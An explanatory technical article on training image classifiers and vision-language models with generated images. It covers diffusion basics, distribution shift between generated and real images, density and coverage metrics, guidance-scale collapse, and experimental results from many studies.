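# Training multimodal models on images from text-to-image generators: distribution shift, filtering, diversity and cost

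## Generated images as training data

A text-to-image (T2I) generator is a model that produces an image from a written prompt. Because the prompt describes what the image should show, it can serve as a label, which makes the generator a possible source of labelled training images for other models. A fully synthetic dataset contains only generated images. A mixed dataset also includes real ones, mostly photographs.

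Datasets of generated images are used to train both classifiers, which assign an image to one of a fixed list of categories, and vision-language models (VLMs), which learn from images and text together. VLM training changes many things at once, so much of the evidence on why generated images help or hurt comes from classifiers, where a researcher can swap the images and hold the rest fixed.

### From noise to image

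Most T2I generators are diffusion models. To train one, researchers take a real image $x_0$ and blend it with random noise $\varepsilon$ in varying amounts. In the notation of Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model*, the blend at step $t$ is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so that $x_t$ runs from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. A neural network receives $x_t$ and $t$ and learns to predict $\varepsilon$; the training loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the noise actually added. Generation runs the other way. The sampler starts from pure noise, removes a little of it using the network's estimate, and repeats this, often for some tens of steps, until an image remains. Some newer generators use flow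 matching, in which the network learns a velocity that carries noise to an image along a smooth path. For someone who only wants training images the difference is small, since noise and a prompt still go in and an image still comes out.

The prompt influences every denoising step. A text encoder turns the words into vectors, and layers inside the denoising network use these vectors to update each region of the half-finished image. *StableRep* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2023) describes the generator as a function of text and noise. Changing the noise while keeping the text fixed produces another picture of the same thing. How much the pictures differ depends on the generator, the prompt and sampling settings such as the guidance scale. A higher guidance scale makes the generator follow the prompt more strictly but usually reduces variety.

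Running every diffusion step on all of an image's pixels is slow. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) cites about five days on one A100 graphics processor to generate 50,000 images with an earlier pixel-based model. The paper instead runs diffusion on a compressed version of the image, using an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image and rebuild it. The encoder turns the image into a small grid of numbers called the latent. With a reduction factor of 8, a 512-by-512 image becomes a 64-by-64 grid. After diffusion, the decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. The autoencoder is usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), which is trained with a slight penalty that keeps the latents close to a standard normal distribution.

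In a latent diffusion generator, the VAE's decoder produces every pixel. Rombach and colleagues chose a mild compression that drops mostly fine detail people cannot see, but a neural network may still be sensitive to that detail. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (Adamkiewicz, Moser et al., 2026) cites earlier findings that convolutional networks, a standard type of image classifier, rely heavily on texture and on variation at the scale of a few pixels. A generated image can therefore look perfect to a person and still differ from a photograph in ways that a model picks up during training.

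### Two kinds of vision-language model

CLIP learns to match images with captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). One encoder turns an image into a vector, and another does the same for a text. Given a batch of $N$ pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. Each batch held 32,768 pairs, which gives over a billion false pairings.

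CLIP can classify images without training on the task, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a short text for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the category whose text vector is closest to the image's vector. On ImageNet, the standard test with 1,000 categories, CLIP matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on. Researchers often use the same similarity between image and text, called CLIPScore, to filter generated images.

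The second kind of model is an assistant that answers questions about a picture in ordinary sentences. An early and widely copied example is LLaVA, described in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023). *LLaRA* (2024), a robotics paper that builds on LLaVA, describes its three parts as a vision encoder, a language model, and an adapter that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can process alongside the words of the question. Developers fine-tune the adapter and the language model on triples of image, question and answer. LLaVA's set had about 150,000 triples, with real images and text that a language model wrote from an existing object-detection dataset.

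The assistant's behavior reflects its training data quite directly. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), the follow-up paper, reports that LLaVA tended to answer "yes" to yes/no questions and attributes this to the lack of such questions in its training data. When an image does not match its text, training CLIP on it pulls the image's vector towards the wrong caption, while training an assistant on it rewards an answer that the image contradicts, which plausibly teaches the model to rely less on the image.

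### One training example from start to finish

*VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pipeline that needs only the name of a task from its user. One of its example questions is "which object is closer to the camera: the dumpster or the candle?" The pipeline produces such an example in several steps, and each step can fail in a different way.

1. **Contents.** The user names the task, here a comparison of depth. The software then draws objects, attributes, scenes and styles at random from a pool that a language model has written. If the pool is narrow, the dataset repeats itself.
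2. **Text.** A language model (OpenAI's GPT-5.2) writes the question, the answer and the image prompt together. The prompt has to spell out the fact that settles the answer, so in this case it must put the dumpster nearer than the candle. A vague question, or a prompt that leaves the depth open, spoils the example before any image exists.
3. **Image.** The generator (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image) draws the scene. It may omit the candle or place it in front. When Zhou and colleagues went through 140 generation attempts by hand, they found 31 wrong images.
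4. **Check.** A language model rewrites question and answer as one statement, along the lines of "the dumpster is closer to the camera than the candle". A verifier, here the multimodal model Gemini 3 Pro, gives a yes or no on whether the image matches. After a no, the pipeline can request a small edit and try again, or else drop the example. The verifier errs in both directions: it passed a sailboat whose bow pointed right when the statement had it pointing left, and it rejected a forklift that did face the camera as stated.
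5. **Training.** The accepted triple joins 9,999 others, spread evenly over ten tasks, and a VLM trains on them for one pass. The risk at this stage is that the VLM loses abilities the new data does not exercise. For one of their three models Zhou and colleagues froze the language part to limit such forgetting.

Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open vision-language model from Alibaba, improved clearly on the targeted skills, rising from 66.0% to 76.5% on CV-Bench-3D, a test of spatial perception. On ten broader or more specialised tests, its scores changed little and in both directions, from a gain of 1.6 points on 3DSRBench, a test of 3D spatial reasoning, to a loss of 1.4 points on a spatial puzzle benchmark.

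None of the five steps would catch a set of images that, as a whole, is unlike real photographs. All 10,000 could be correct and still show the same soft light, camera height and clean dumpster. The verifier would miss this because it examines one image at a time.

### The generator's distribution and the real one

Write $p$ for the distribution of real images and labels on which a model will face its test, and $q$ for the distribution that the generator samples from. Training on generated data looks for a model $f$ with a low average loss under $q$,

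$$R_q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big],$$

while the number anyone cares about is the same average under $p$. The difference between the two distributions is the distribution shift. Generating more images gives a better estimate of $R_q$ and does nothing to bring $q$ closer to $p$, so past some point extra images stop helping even though they cost little to make. A filter does change $q$, but only by deletion. It can throw out the wrong dumpsters and cannot supply a kind of dumpster that the generator never draws.

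$q$ can fall short in fidelity or in diversity. Fidelity is how real each generated image looks and how well it matches its prompt. Diversity is how much the images generated for the same concept differ from one another. Five hundred copies of one flawless picture of a retriever have perfect fidelity and no diversity, and a classifier would learn next to nothing from the last 499. Five hundred pictures of varied dogs, a third of them spaniels labelled "retriever", are diverse but have poor fidelity. Adamkiewicz and colleagues similarly distinguish the realism of single samples from the realism of the distribution. People judge generators almost entirely by looking at single samples, which cannot show diversity.

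The most direct test of $q$ is Synth-to-Real accuracy, the accuracy on real images of a model trained only on generated ones. *Synthetic Data from Diffusion Models Improves ImageNet Classification* (Azizi, Kornblith and colleagues, 2023) uses a version called classification accuracy score, which fixes the classifier (ResNet-50) and the test (ImageNet). The score drops if either fidelity or diversity is poor, but it does not by itself show which. The test also applies cleanly only to models trained from scratch. The VLM in the dumpster example had already learned from many real images before it saw any generated ones, so its 76.5% measures what the generated set added to that knowledge, and $q$ could be poor despite that result.

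### Reasons for using generated images

Zhou and colleagues cite control over image content, the most important reason to train VLMs on generated images. Web photographs reflect what people like to photograph, and few show a dumpster and a candle at known distances. A generator can produce that combination on request, along with the same scene from above or with the order reversed. The pipeline also sets the answer before the image is generated, whereas labelling depth in a photograph takes a person or a measuring instrument. The distances are known only to the extent that the image matches the prompt, so the pipeline includes a verifier.

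Privacy and licensing are the other common motives for training on generated images. He, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Is synthetic data from generative models ready for image recognition?*, name both, along with the cost of collecting and labelling by hand. These concerns are strongest in face recognition, where Boutros, Struc and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data for Face Recognition*, describe legal and ethical concerns about training on the biometric data of real people. Generated images do not remove these problems, and much of the rights question passes to whoever trained the generator, because the generator also learned from other people's images. Stable Diffusion, for example, learned from large uncurated web collections. Tian and colleagues list attribution among the difficulties they leave open.

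In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images*, Geng, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) question whether the generator is needed at all, since relevant real images can be retrieved from its training data. By the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing data cannot add information about its source, generated images hold no information about that training data that the original images lacked. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a CLIP model on 139,000 images from Stable Diffusion and another on 139,000 real images retrieved from LAION-2B, the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion. Accuracy at recognising aircraft types rose from 64.9% to 68.7% with the generated images and to 82.7% with the retrieved ones. The retrieved images matched or beat the generated ones on all five tasks tested.

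This is a strong argument against generating pictures of things that are already common on the web, and a weaker one against generating images such as the dumpster and the candle. The theorem limits how much information the images can carry about LAION-2B, but a pipeline like VisionFoundry also adds outside knowledge through the language model that writes the questions and the verifier that rejects failures. And a combination missing from the source data cannot be retrieved. Geng and colleagues suggest generating such combinations, and they grant that generated images remain useful where the source data is private, proprietary or too large to download.

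### Early history, 2022–2023

The hope that generated images could replace real ones in training rests largely on three papers. In October 2022, He and colleagues used the open generator GLIDE to make images for 17 classification tasks. Tuning CLIP's final layer on these images raised accuracy by 4.31 points on average for the smaller of two CLIP models, but a classifier trained from scratch needed 50,000 generated images to match about 9,500 real ones. In April 2023, Azizi and colleagues reached 69.24% accuracy on ImageNet with generated images alone, against 73.09% with real images and 63.02% with the best earlier generator. Adding 1.2 million generated images to the 1.2 million real ones raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.39% to 78.17% under a longer training recipe. Their generator, Google's Imagen, had been fine-tuned on ImageNet, so these results show how well a generator can imitate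 a dataset its users already have. In June 2023, Tian and colleagues introduced StableRep, which trains an image encoder to treat several images generated from one prompt as matches for each other. When captions were added to the training, 20 million generated images gave better accuracy than CLIP got from 50 million real ones. Part of this gain came from the training method, since ordinary CLIP did worse on generated images than on real ones, with zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 34.9% against 40.2%. Tian and colleagues suspected the cause was generated images that did not match their captions.

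Adamkiewicz and colleagues tested whether better generators would close the remaining gap with real training data. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100,000 images from each of thirteen open generators released between 2022 and 2025, using only the class name as the prompt. The newer generators followed prompts more faithfully, but classifiers trained on their images were less accurate on real images.

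## How generated images differ from real ones

The drop in accuracy is steep. Adamkiewicz and colleagues chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and made 500 images per class with each generator, as many as in their comparison set of photographs. They used a guidance scale of 2.0 and 50 denoising steps, or four for distilled generators, which are trained to reach a slower model's result in fewer steps. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each set and tested it on 50 real photographs per class, where random guessing would score 0.5%. For some generators they also trained a detector, which draws boxes around objects, and a segmentation model, which outlines them pixel by pixel.

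| Training images | Release | Accuracy on real test images (%) | Accuracy on the generator's own test images (%) | Detection on real images (AP) | Segmentation on real images (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | – | 73.0 | – | 20.2 | 75.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Oct 2022 | 45.5 | 79.6 | 11.9 | 49.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 | Feb 2024 | 39.4 | 92.6 | 11.0 | 40.2 |
| Flux-dev | Aug 2024 | 19.3 | 95.5 | 6.5 | 27.9 |
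| Lumina 2 | Jan 2025 | 24.7 | 93.3 | 6.1 | 26.0 |
| Qwen-Image | Aug 2025 | 9.9 | 97.9 | 3.1 | 12.6 |

The usual scores are AP (average precision) for detection and mIoU (mean intersection over union) for segmentation, and higher is better for both. SAM 3, a segmentation model, supplied the reference labels for both tasks. Qwen-Image's pictures yielded 14% of the score of real photographs in classification, 15% in detection and 17% in segmentation. Stable Diffusion 1.5's yielded 62%, 59% and 66%. For each generator, the loss was similar across the three tasks, which used three different networks, so the cause is probably the images and not some quirk of classifiers.

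The general decline has exceptions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, both from 2023, gave 30.5%, well below Stable Diffusion 3.0 a year later. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (38.9%) did better than the large version (28.2%). Distilled generators did badly whatever their date, with 10.3% for SDXL-Turbo, 15.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo and 16.1% for Flux-schnell.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues also found that classifiers were less accurate when trained on images from generators with higher scores on either GenEval or CLIPScore, which measure how well an image matches its prompt. GenEval checks whether the image has the colours, positions and number of objects that the prompt asked for. Developers use both scores to show that a generator has improved. The pattern held for ResNet-50 and for three small networks of newer design. A plausible reason for the lower accuracy is that a prompt such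 as "goldfish" leaves nearly everything else about the image open, and a generator that follows the prompt closely produces a typical goldfish. Newer generators often put the object in the centre, in sharp focus, against a plain or blurred background.

### Texture and fine detail

To find out which information in generated images makes them worse training data, Adamkiewicz and colleagues converted both real and generated images into forms that keep some information and drop the rest, then trained and tested classifiers within each form. The performance gap between training on real and generated images should shrink if the dropped information was causing the problem, and widen if it wasn't.

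One test kept structure and removed texture. It used Depth Anything V2 to estimate each pixel's distance from the camera, producing depth maps that preserve a scene's shapes and layout but not its colour or surface. The gap between real and generated images was smaller on these maps than on ordinary images. A second test kept texture and removed structure. It used BagNet, a classifier that works only on patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so can use a dog's fur but not its outline. This gap was larger than the one for ordinary images. Both methods discard a lot of information and lower the best result possible with real images too, so lost information alone cannot explain why one gap narrowed and the other widened.

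The filters split images another way. Brightness changes slowly across a painted wall and quickly across fur or gravel, and a frequency spectrum records how much of an image consists of slow changes and how much of quick ones. In photographs the amplitude falls off roughly as a power of the frequency $f$,

$$S(f) \propto f^{-\alpha},$$

and earlier work that Adamkiewicz and colleagues cite found that diffusion generators stray from this curve, often towards too much high-frequency content. A low-pass filter keeps the slow changes and a high-pass filter the quick ones. The paper prints its two cut-offs the wrong way round, but apparently the low-pass images kept the lowest fifth of the range that a pixel grid can hold and the high-pass images the top fifth. With low-pass images the classifiers did about as well, relative to real data, as with full images. With high-pass images the gap was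 larger.

Part of this loss probably comes from the VAE. According to *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), compressing images with a VAE loses visual information. Even with a perfect diffusion model, a latent generator would still pass its output through the VAE's decoder, and a better prompt or stricter verifier could not restore the lost detail.

The VAE may explain some of the gap between generated images and photographs. It explains much less of why newer generators do worse, because Stable Diffusion 1.5, which performed best, also uses a VAE.

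A new model can also inherit the decoder's errors. In the same study, the researchers converted a latent generator into one that works directly on pixels. Training on the latent generator's own images was fast, but the new generator inherited errors from both the old one and its VAE decoder. Training on real images alone was much slower. Mixing the two kept most of the speed, and the real images restored detail that the compression had removed.

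### Density and coverage

Texture and frequency are properties of single images. The narrowing of a whole set needs a measure that compares sets, and the usual pair comes from Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*. A network first turns every image into a vector, so that similar images lie close together. Let $X_1,\dots,X_N$ be the real images and $Y_1,\dots,Y_M$ the generated ones. Around each real image $X_i$, draw a ball $B_i$ that reaches just to its $k$-th nearest real neighbour. The balls are small where real images crowd together and large where they are sparse. Then

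$$\text{density}=\frac{1}{kM}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\,Y_j\in B_i\,],\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\,\text{some }Y_j\in B_i\,].$$

Density measures how many balls each generated image falls into. Coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one generated image.

A small one-dimensional example shows how the two can differ. The example has nine photographs of retrievers, three on grass at positions 0, 1 and 2, three on sofas at 10, 11 and 12, and three in snow at 20, 21 and 22. With $k=2$, the ball around the photograph at 0 reaches from −2 to 2, the one at 1 from 0 to 2, and the one at 2 from 0 to 4. The other two groups repeat this pattern. We can now compare three generated sets of six images each.

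| Generated set | Positions | Balls hit, in total | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.5, 3, 10.5, 13, 20.5, 23 | 12 | 12/(2·6) = 1.0 | 9/9 = 1.0 |
| Collapsed | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 18 | 18/(2·6) = 1.5 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
| Shifted | 3, 5, 6, 15, 16, 17 | 1 | 1/(2·6) = 0.08 | 1/9 = 0.11 |

Every image in the collapsed set is an excellent picture of a retriever on grass. Each lies where the balls around three photographs overlap, so density is higher than for the varied set, but the photographs of retrievers on sofas and in snow have no generated neighbour. In the shifted set, nearly every image falls between the groups of photographs and does not closely resemble any photograph.

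Density can exceed 1 because the balls overlap. Its expected value is 1 when the two distributions are identical. In that case, if the other $N-1$ real images and one generated image are ranked by their distance from a given real image, the generated image is equally likely to take any of the $N$ places. It therefore falls inside that real image's ball with probability $k/N$. Summing over the $N$ balls and dividing by $k$ gives 1.

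The ball around a real image contains no generated images only if its $k$ nearest images, real and generated combined, are all real. With large sets of equal size, this happens with probability close to $1/2^k$, so coverage should approach $1-1/2^k$. Naeem and colleagues recommend $k=5$ and 10,000 images on each side, for which a perfect generator would score about 0.969. A density well above 1 means that generated images fall in the most crowded parts of the real set more often than real images do. If coverage is also low, the generated images miss much of the rest of the real set, which is the pattern expected of a collapsed set. Deleting images from a generated set can raise its density but never its coverage.

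The pair has known weaknesses:

- Coverage needs only one neighbour per real image. In a simulation in *Probabilistic Precision and Recall Towards Reliable Evaluation of Generative Models* (2023), it stayed at 1 while the generated distribution grew steadily more diverse.
- The same work found density biased and unstable with 10,000 samples or fewer, whereas *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) found it unreliable as the number of samples grows large.
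- Outliers among the real images can inflate density, which led *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) to propose versions that limit their influence.

Density and coverage are therefore not very reliable as absolute values, but more reliable for comparing generators when the real images, features and number of samples are the same.

### Class names against captions

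Adamkiewicz and colleagues compared generated images with real ones using 100,000 samples and the image encoder of a CLIP model. Classifiers trained on the generated images were more accurate on real photographs when coverage was higher and density was lower. Many of the generators that produced poor classifiers had high density, a sign that their images had collapsed into a narrow range. SDXL, Sana and Stable Diffusion 2.1 had both low density and low coverage, which suggests that their images had shifted away from the real ones, as in the last row of the example. SDXL, for instance, tends to produce art-like pictures when the prompt does not ask for a photograph.

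They then added a detailed caption after the class name in each prompt. GPT-4.1-nano, a small language model, wrote the captions, describing the foreground, background and visible objects of each real training image in two or three sentences. Coverage rose strongly, density fell, and the classifiers improved, most of all for the generators that had done worst with class names alone. Qwen-Image, last in the table above, was among those that did well with captions. On their project page, Adamkiewicz and colleagues therefore limit the downward trend to simple captions.

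The number of different captions also mattered. With only 100 captions per class and five images made from each, the generators that depended most on captions gained less from additional images. Captions improved accuracy on ordinary images, depth maps and low-pass images, but did little for the 9-by-9 patches or high-pass images, which mainly capture texture. A prompt can control the objects and setting in an image, but it has little effect on how the generator renders textures such as fur.

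With captions, much of the remaining gap seems to come from distribution shift and poor detail, and less from collapse. Training sets for vision-language models probably fall between the two conditions, because their prompts are usually long but are written by a language model and don't describe real photographs. Captions of real images carry over the variety of those images, including odd angles and cluttered rooms that a language model might never include in a prompt. People who generate images because they lack real ones can't write such captions.

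### Easy to recognise, poor to learn from

The table's fourth column shows that the classifiers did not simply fail to learn. The classifier trained on Qwen-Image, for example, reached 97.9% accuracy on new images from that generator. The three classifiers with the highest accuracy on their own generators' test images (SDXL-Turbo, Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo) had the three lowest accuracies on photographs. Images from these generators differ so clearly between classes that they are easy to classify.

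Adamkiewicz and colleagues found the same pattern in the reverse test, where they trained a classifier on real images and tested it on generated ones (Real-to-Synth). It did comparatively well, and better with newer generators, while Synth-to-Real accuracy fell. A classifier trained only on typical retrievers doesn't learn the limits of the class and may mistake an unusual retriever for a Labrador, whereas training on the full range of real retrievers is enough to recognise a typical one. Captions reduced the asymmetry without removing it.

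In *GenSyn10*, Khan, Anwar and Hassan (2026) found a similar asymmetry with generators from late 2025. They used FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512 to make 60,000 images of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. Classifiers trained on the real CIFAR-10 scored up to 96.86% on the generated images, but fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the generated images cut its accuracy on real ones from 93.7% to 52.0%.

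Some of that loss is ordinary forgetting, which any new training data can cause. The loss also varied a great deal between networks. A vision transformer, ViT-Base, lost nothing (95.0% before, 95.1% after), though Khan and colleagues also fine-tuned it at half the learning rate. Their images had been shrunk from 512 pixels per side to 32, which removes most fine texture. After training for the task, the same networks still distinguished real from generated images with 97% to 99.9% accuracy for generators seen in training, and 79% to 96% for one not seen in training, so the two sets differ in more than fine detail.

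*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) examines how much such separability matters in theory. If no kind of image in the real distribution $p$ is missing or too rare in the generator's distribution $q$, the usual learning guarantees carry over. If some real images lie where $q$ has no probability, the loss on generated data does not depend on how a classifier labels them. A flexible enough classifier can then be nearly perfect under $q$ and as wrong as possible on that part of $p$, however many generated images it trains on. This is true even when the two distributions are arbitrarily close by a common measure of distance.

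A guarantee returns if the classifier's output and the true labelling can change only gradually from one image to a similar one. For a classifier $f$ and the best possible classifier $f^*$,

$$\text{err}_p(f)-\text{err}_p(f^*)\;\le\;P_{x\sim p}(x\notin U),$$

where $U$ is a union of balls around the generated images that $f$ labels as $f^*$ would. A ball is larger where both the classifier and the true labelling are far from a tie. The right-hand side is the chance that a real image lies out of reach of the generated set, which makes it a relative of one minus coverage.

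Odunlami and colleagues used a vision-language model to caption 10,400 ImageNet photographs of big cats and bears, then recreated the photographs from the captions with four recent generators. A classifier distinguished the recreations from the originals almost perfectly, even though the captions had matched the contents of the two sets. The researchers also deliberately trained a classifier to fail on real images, using correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled real ones. It misclassified 0.5% of generated images and 99.25% of real ones.

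Normal training would almost never produce such a thing. Odunlami and colleagues found that among 90 ordinary networks trained on one generator's images, error on generated test images predicted error on real ones well, with an $r^2$ of up to 0.92. This does not conflict with the table above, because the table compares generators using a fixed network. A generated test set can apparently help to choose a network, but it is a bad guide for choosing a generator.

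### Limits and later tests

Adamkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge some limits of their study. They used 200 classes, 100,000 training images and only generators with public weights. They trained their classifiers from scratch, so no earlier learning from real photographs could make up for missing texture or variety. A CLIP model or a multimodal assistant has already learned from real photographs, so training on generated images should harm it less. They also chose each classifier's best checkpoint using generated validation images. This is realistic for someone without real data, but it may have favoured checkpoints that fit peculiarities of the generator's images.

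In *Fast and Useful*, Bartkowiak, Michels and colleagues (2026) challenge the use of a fixed guidance scale. They trained a ResNet-50 on 500 generated images for each of 100 ImageNet classes, using short class-name prompts. At default guidance, the newer generators gave lower accuracy than Stable Diffusion 1.5, as Adamkiewicz and colleagues would predict. Accuracy was 23.6% for the base version of FLUX.2-klein, 17.6% for Z-Image and 21.1% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, against 32.9% for Stable Diffusion 1.5. With guidance switched off, the three newer generators reached 45.1%, 45.6% and 44.9%. Stable Diffusion 1.5 still led, with 52.1% at guidance 2.

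Much of the decline therefore seems to come from how people sample the newer generators, though a gap of about seven points remains. The original study used a guidance scale of 2.0 for every model, which may not have been a fair comparison. When Bartkowiak and colleagues trained fast generators to imitate the early steps of their slower base models, using guidance 2 for the base model instead of no guidance lowered classifier accuracy by about 12 points for FLUX.2-klein and by under 3 for SD-Turbo.

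Bartkowiak and colleagues confirmed two other findings. Distilled generators did worst, with the three main ones they tested scoring 14.0% to 18.3%. Across 186 generated sets, accuracy rose with recall, an older metric related to coverage that draws its balls around generated images instead of real ones. They measured recall with features from a different network, DINOv3, so the link between variety and accuracy does not depend on how CLIP measures similarity. They caution that the sets share prompts and random seeds, and that the correlation does not prove causation.

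The ranking of generators also changes with the task. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), detectors trained only on images edited with FLUX.2 Dev fell to 30.0 mAP (mean average precision) on a test set of camouflaged objects, while those trained on images edited with a Qwen model kept 54.9. An edited image can inherit the layout of the original, so a generator that composes monotonous scenes from short prompts may be at less of a disadvantage when editing. *DermaFlux* (2026) offers a counter-example, in which skin-lesion classifiers learned more from 6,000 images by a newer rectified-flow generator (a type of flow-matching model) than from 6,000 by an older one built on Stable Diffusion. Both generators were specialised for lesions, which may matter more than their age.

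The evidence on closed generators is thin, and the best of it comes from medical imaging. In *Can General-Purpose Generative AI Supply Training Data for Medical Vision Models?*, Peng, Lam and colleagues (2026) made training images with Google's Nano Banana and compared them with real ones for fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one. For pneumonia on chest X-rays, networks trained on generated images scored 0.877, against 0.908 for real images, on one test set, and 0.792 against 0.845 on another. For kidney stones on CT scans, the scores were 0.711 and 0.749.

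None of these differences was statistically significant, but all three favour real images and the intervals are wide (0.600 to 0.823 for kidney stones), so the study does not establish that real and generated images perform equally well. A flaw shared by the whole generated set can also reduce performance considerably. Nano Banana's raw X-rays had digital watermarks and showed too much of the body around the chest. Without cropping, AUROC on the second X-ray set fell from 0.792 to 0.643.

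## How prompts, sampling settings and generators affect diversity

The starting noise, the prompt, the guidance scale and the generator all affect how much the images of one concept differ. Researchers have varied each of these, but only some researchers then trained a model on the images.

### The guidance scale

At each denoising step, guidance uses two predictions from the network, one made with the prompt $c$ and one without it. The sampler combines them as

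$$\hat\varepsilon = \varepsilon(x_t) + w\,\big[\varepsilon(x_t,c)-\varepsilon(x_t)\big],$$

where $w$ is the guidance scale. At $w=1$ the prediction without the prompt cancels out, so $w=1$ amounts to no guidance. Above 1, the sampler goes further than the prompted prediction and exaggerates whatever the prompt changed. Flow-matching generators use the same formula with velocities in place of noise.

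The two predictions reflect how the probability of an image changes from one point to the next, so at each step guidance steers towards a distribution proportional to

$$p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^{w}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of an image without any prompt, and $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability that the prompt fits the image. The exponent narrows the output. Suppose a generator can produce three kinds of dog picture, all equally common without a prompt. The prompt "retriever" fits a close portrait with probability 0.9, a dog half hidden by a sofa with 0.6, and a distant dog in a field with 0.3.

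| Guidance scale $w$ | Portrait | Half hidden | Distant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 64% | 29% | 7% |
| 4 | 83% | 16% | 1% |
| 7.5 | 95% | 5% | under 0.1% |

All the pictures may show retrievers, but at high guidance nearly all of them are portraits.

Real samplers only approximate this target, because combining two predictions at every noise level is not the same as adding noise to the target distribution. Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, worked out the result exactly for a simplified case. They treated the images that fit a prompt as several clusters, and the images made without a prompt as one broad cloud. Guidance then multiplies each cluster's distance from the centre of the cloud by $w$, which exaggerates its features. It also multiplies the probability of each image by a factor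 proportional to

$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{w-1}{2w}\,\lVert z\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $z$ is the starting point, in the noise, of the path that leads to the image. Images that grow from noise close to zero therefore become more common, and the output crowds around one prototype. The fraction in front never exceeds one half, however large $w$ gets, and Pfrommer and colleagues prove a matching limit on the collapse.

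One experiment on FLUX-Klein-9B used prompts whose images split about evenly between two options at guidance scale $w=1$, such as a subject facing left or right. As guidance increased, the option shown in the near-zero-noise prototype made up a growing share of the images, but the other option still appeared.

Lower guidance usually produces better training data. Switching guidance off about doubled classifier accuracy for several newer generators, as described above. Bartkowiak and colleagues also applied strong guidance during only the early or only the late denoising steps, and found that the early steps accounted for much of the lost accuracy. *Your Image Generator Is Your New Private Dataset* (Resmini, Lomurno and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a lower guidance scale and light prompt engineering made Stable Diffusion images close to real ones as training data. However,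 weaker guidance also produces more images that don't match the prompt. Pfrommer and colleagues note that FID, which measures distance from real images, is best at small guidance scales, while Inception Score, which is closer to a measure of single images, keeps rising with guidance.

### From class names to sampled scenes

A prompt that contains only a class name leaves the setting, angle and lighting to the generator. In *Diversity is Definitely Needed*, Shipard, Wiliem and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-50 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 images made from the prompt "an image of a" plus the class name. It reached 60.1% accuracy on the real CIFAR-10 test set. Accuracy rose to 81% with a set of changes meant only to increase variety, one of which was to request images in other styles and media. They chose the best changes for each dataset, which probably inflates the 81% figure.

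Another of their experiments better isolates the effect of diversity. They encoded 60 real images per class as CLIP vectors and generated new images from mixtures of these vectors. The classifier reached 35.0% when each mixture used all 60 vectors and 52.6% when each used three chosen at random. Averages of three vectors are more spread out than averages of 60, which always land near the middle of the class. Both cases used the same generator and source photographs, so the difference in results probably comes from the spread.

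Written captions vary the contents of the images, while templates such as "a photo of a" plus the class name vary little besides the wording of the prompt. Captions of real photographs restore much of the lost variety, as the previous section described. People without real images can choose the contents at random instead, as VisionFoundry does from its pool of objects, scenes and styles.

*PolyGen* (Brusini, Sbrolli and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to train CLIP models. The software picks a concept from a large list and, for variety, one attribute from background, colour, lighting, material, position, perspective and style. A language model, Mistral 7B, then writes a sentence of at most 20 words that includes both. Some concepts still appear far too often, so the researchers generated 100 million captions and thinned them out. A concept that occurs in $n$ captions gets a keeping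 probability of $30/n$, or 1 if $n$ is below 30, so a concept with 3,000 captions would keep about 30. After thinning and the removal of duplicates, 13.1 million captions remained.

Varied captions do not always produce equally varied images. Brusini and colleagues generated pairs of images from captions that differed in one respect, or not at all, and asked a vision-language model, Qwen 2.5-VL, what had changed. Guessing among the six possible answers would be correct 17% of the time. Qwen answered correctly for 25% of pairs from Stable Diffusion 1.5, 37% from SDXL-Turbo and at best 38% from FLUX.1-schnell. In a similar test on the captions themselves, a panel of language models identified the change 74% of the time. Some of the gap may come from Qwen's own mistakes, but the researchers also dropped size from their list of attributes because SDXL-Turbo's images seldom showed it clearly.

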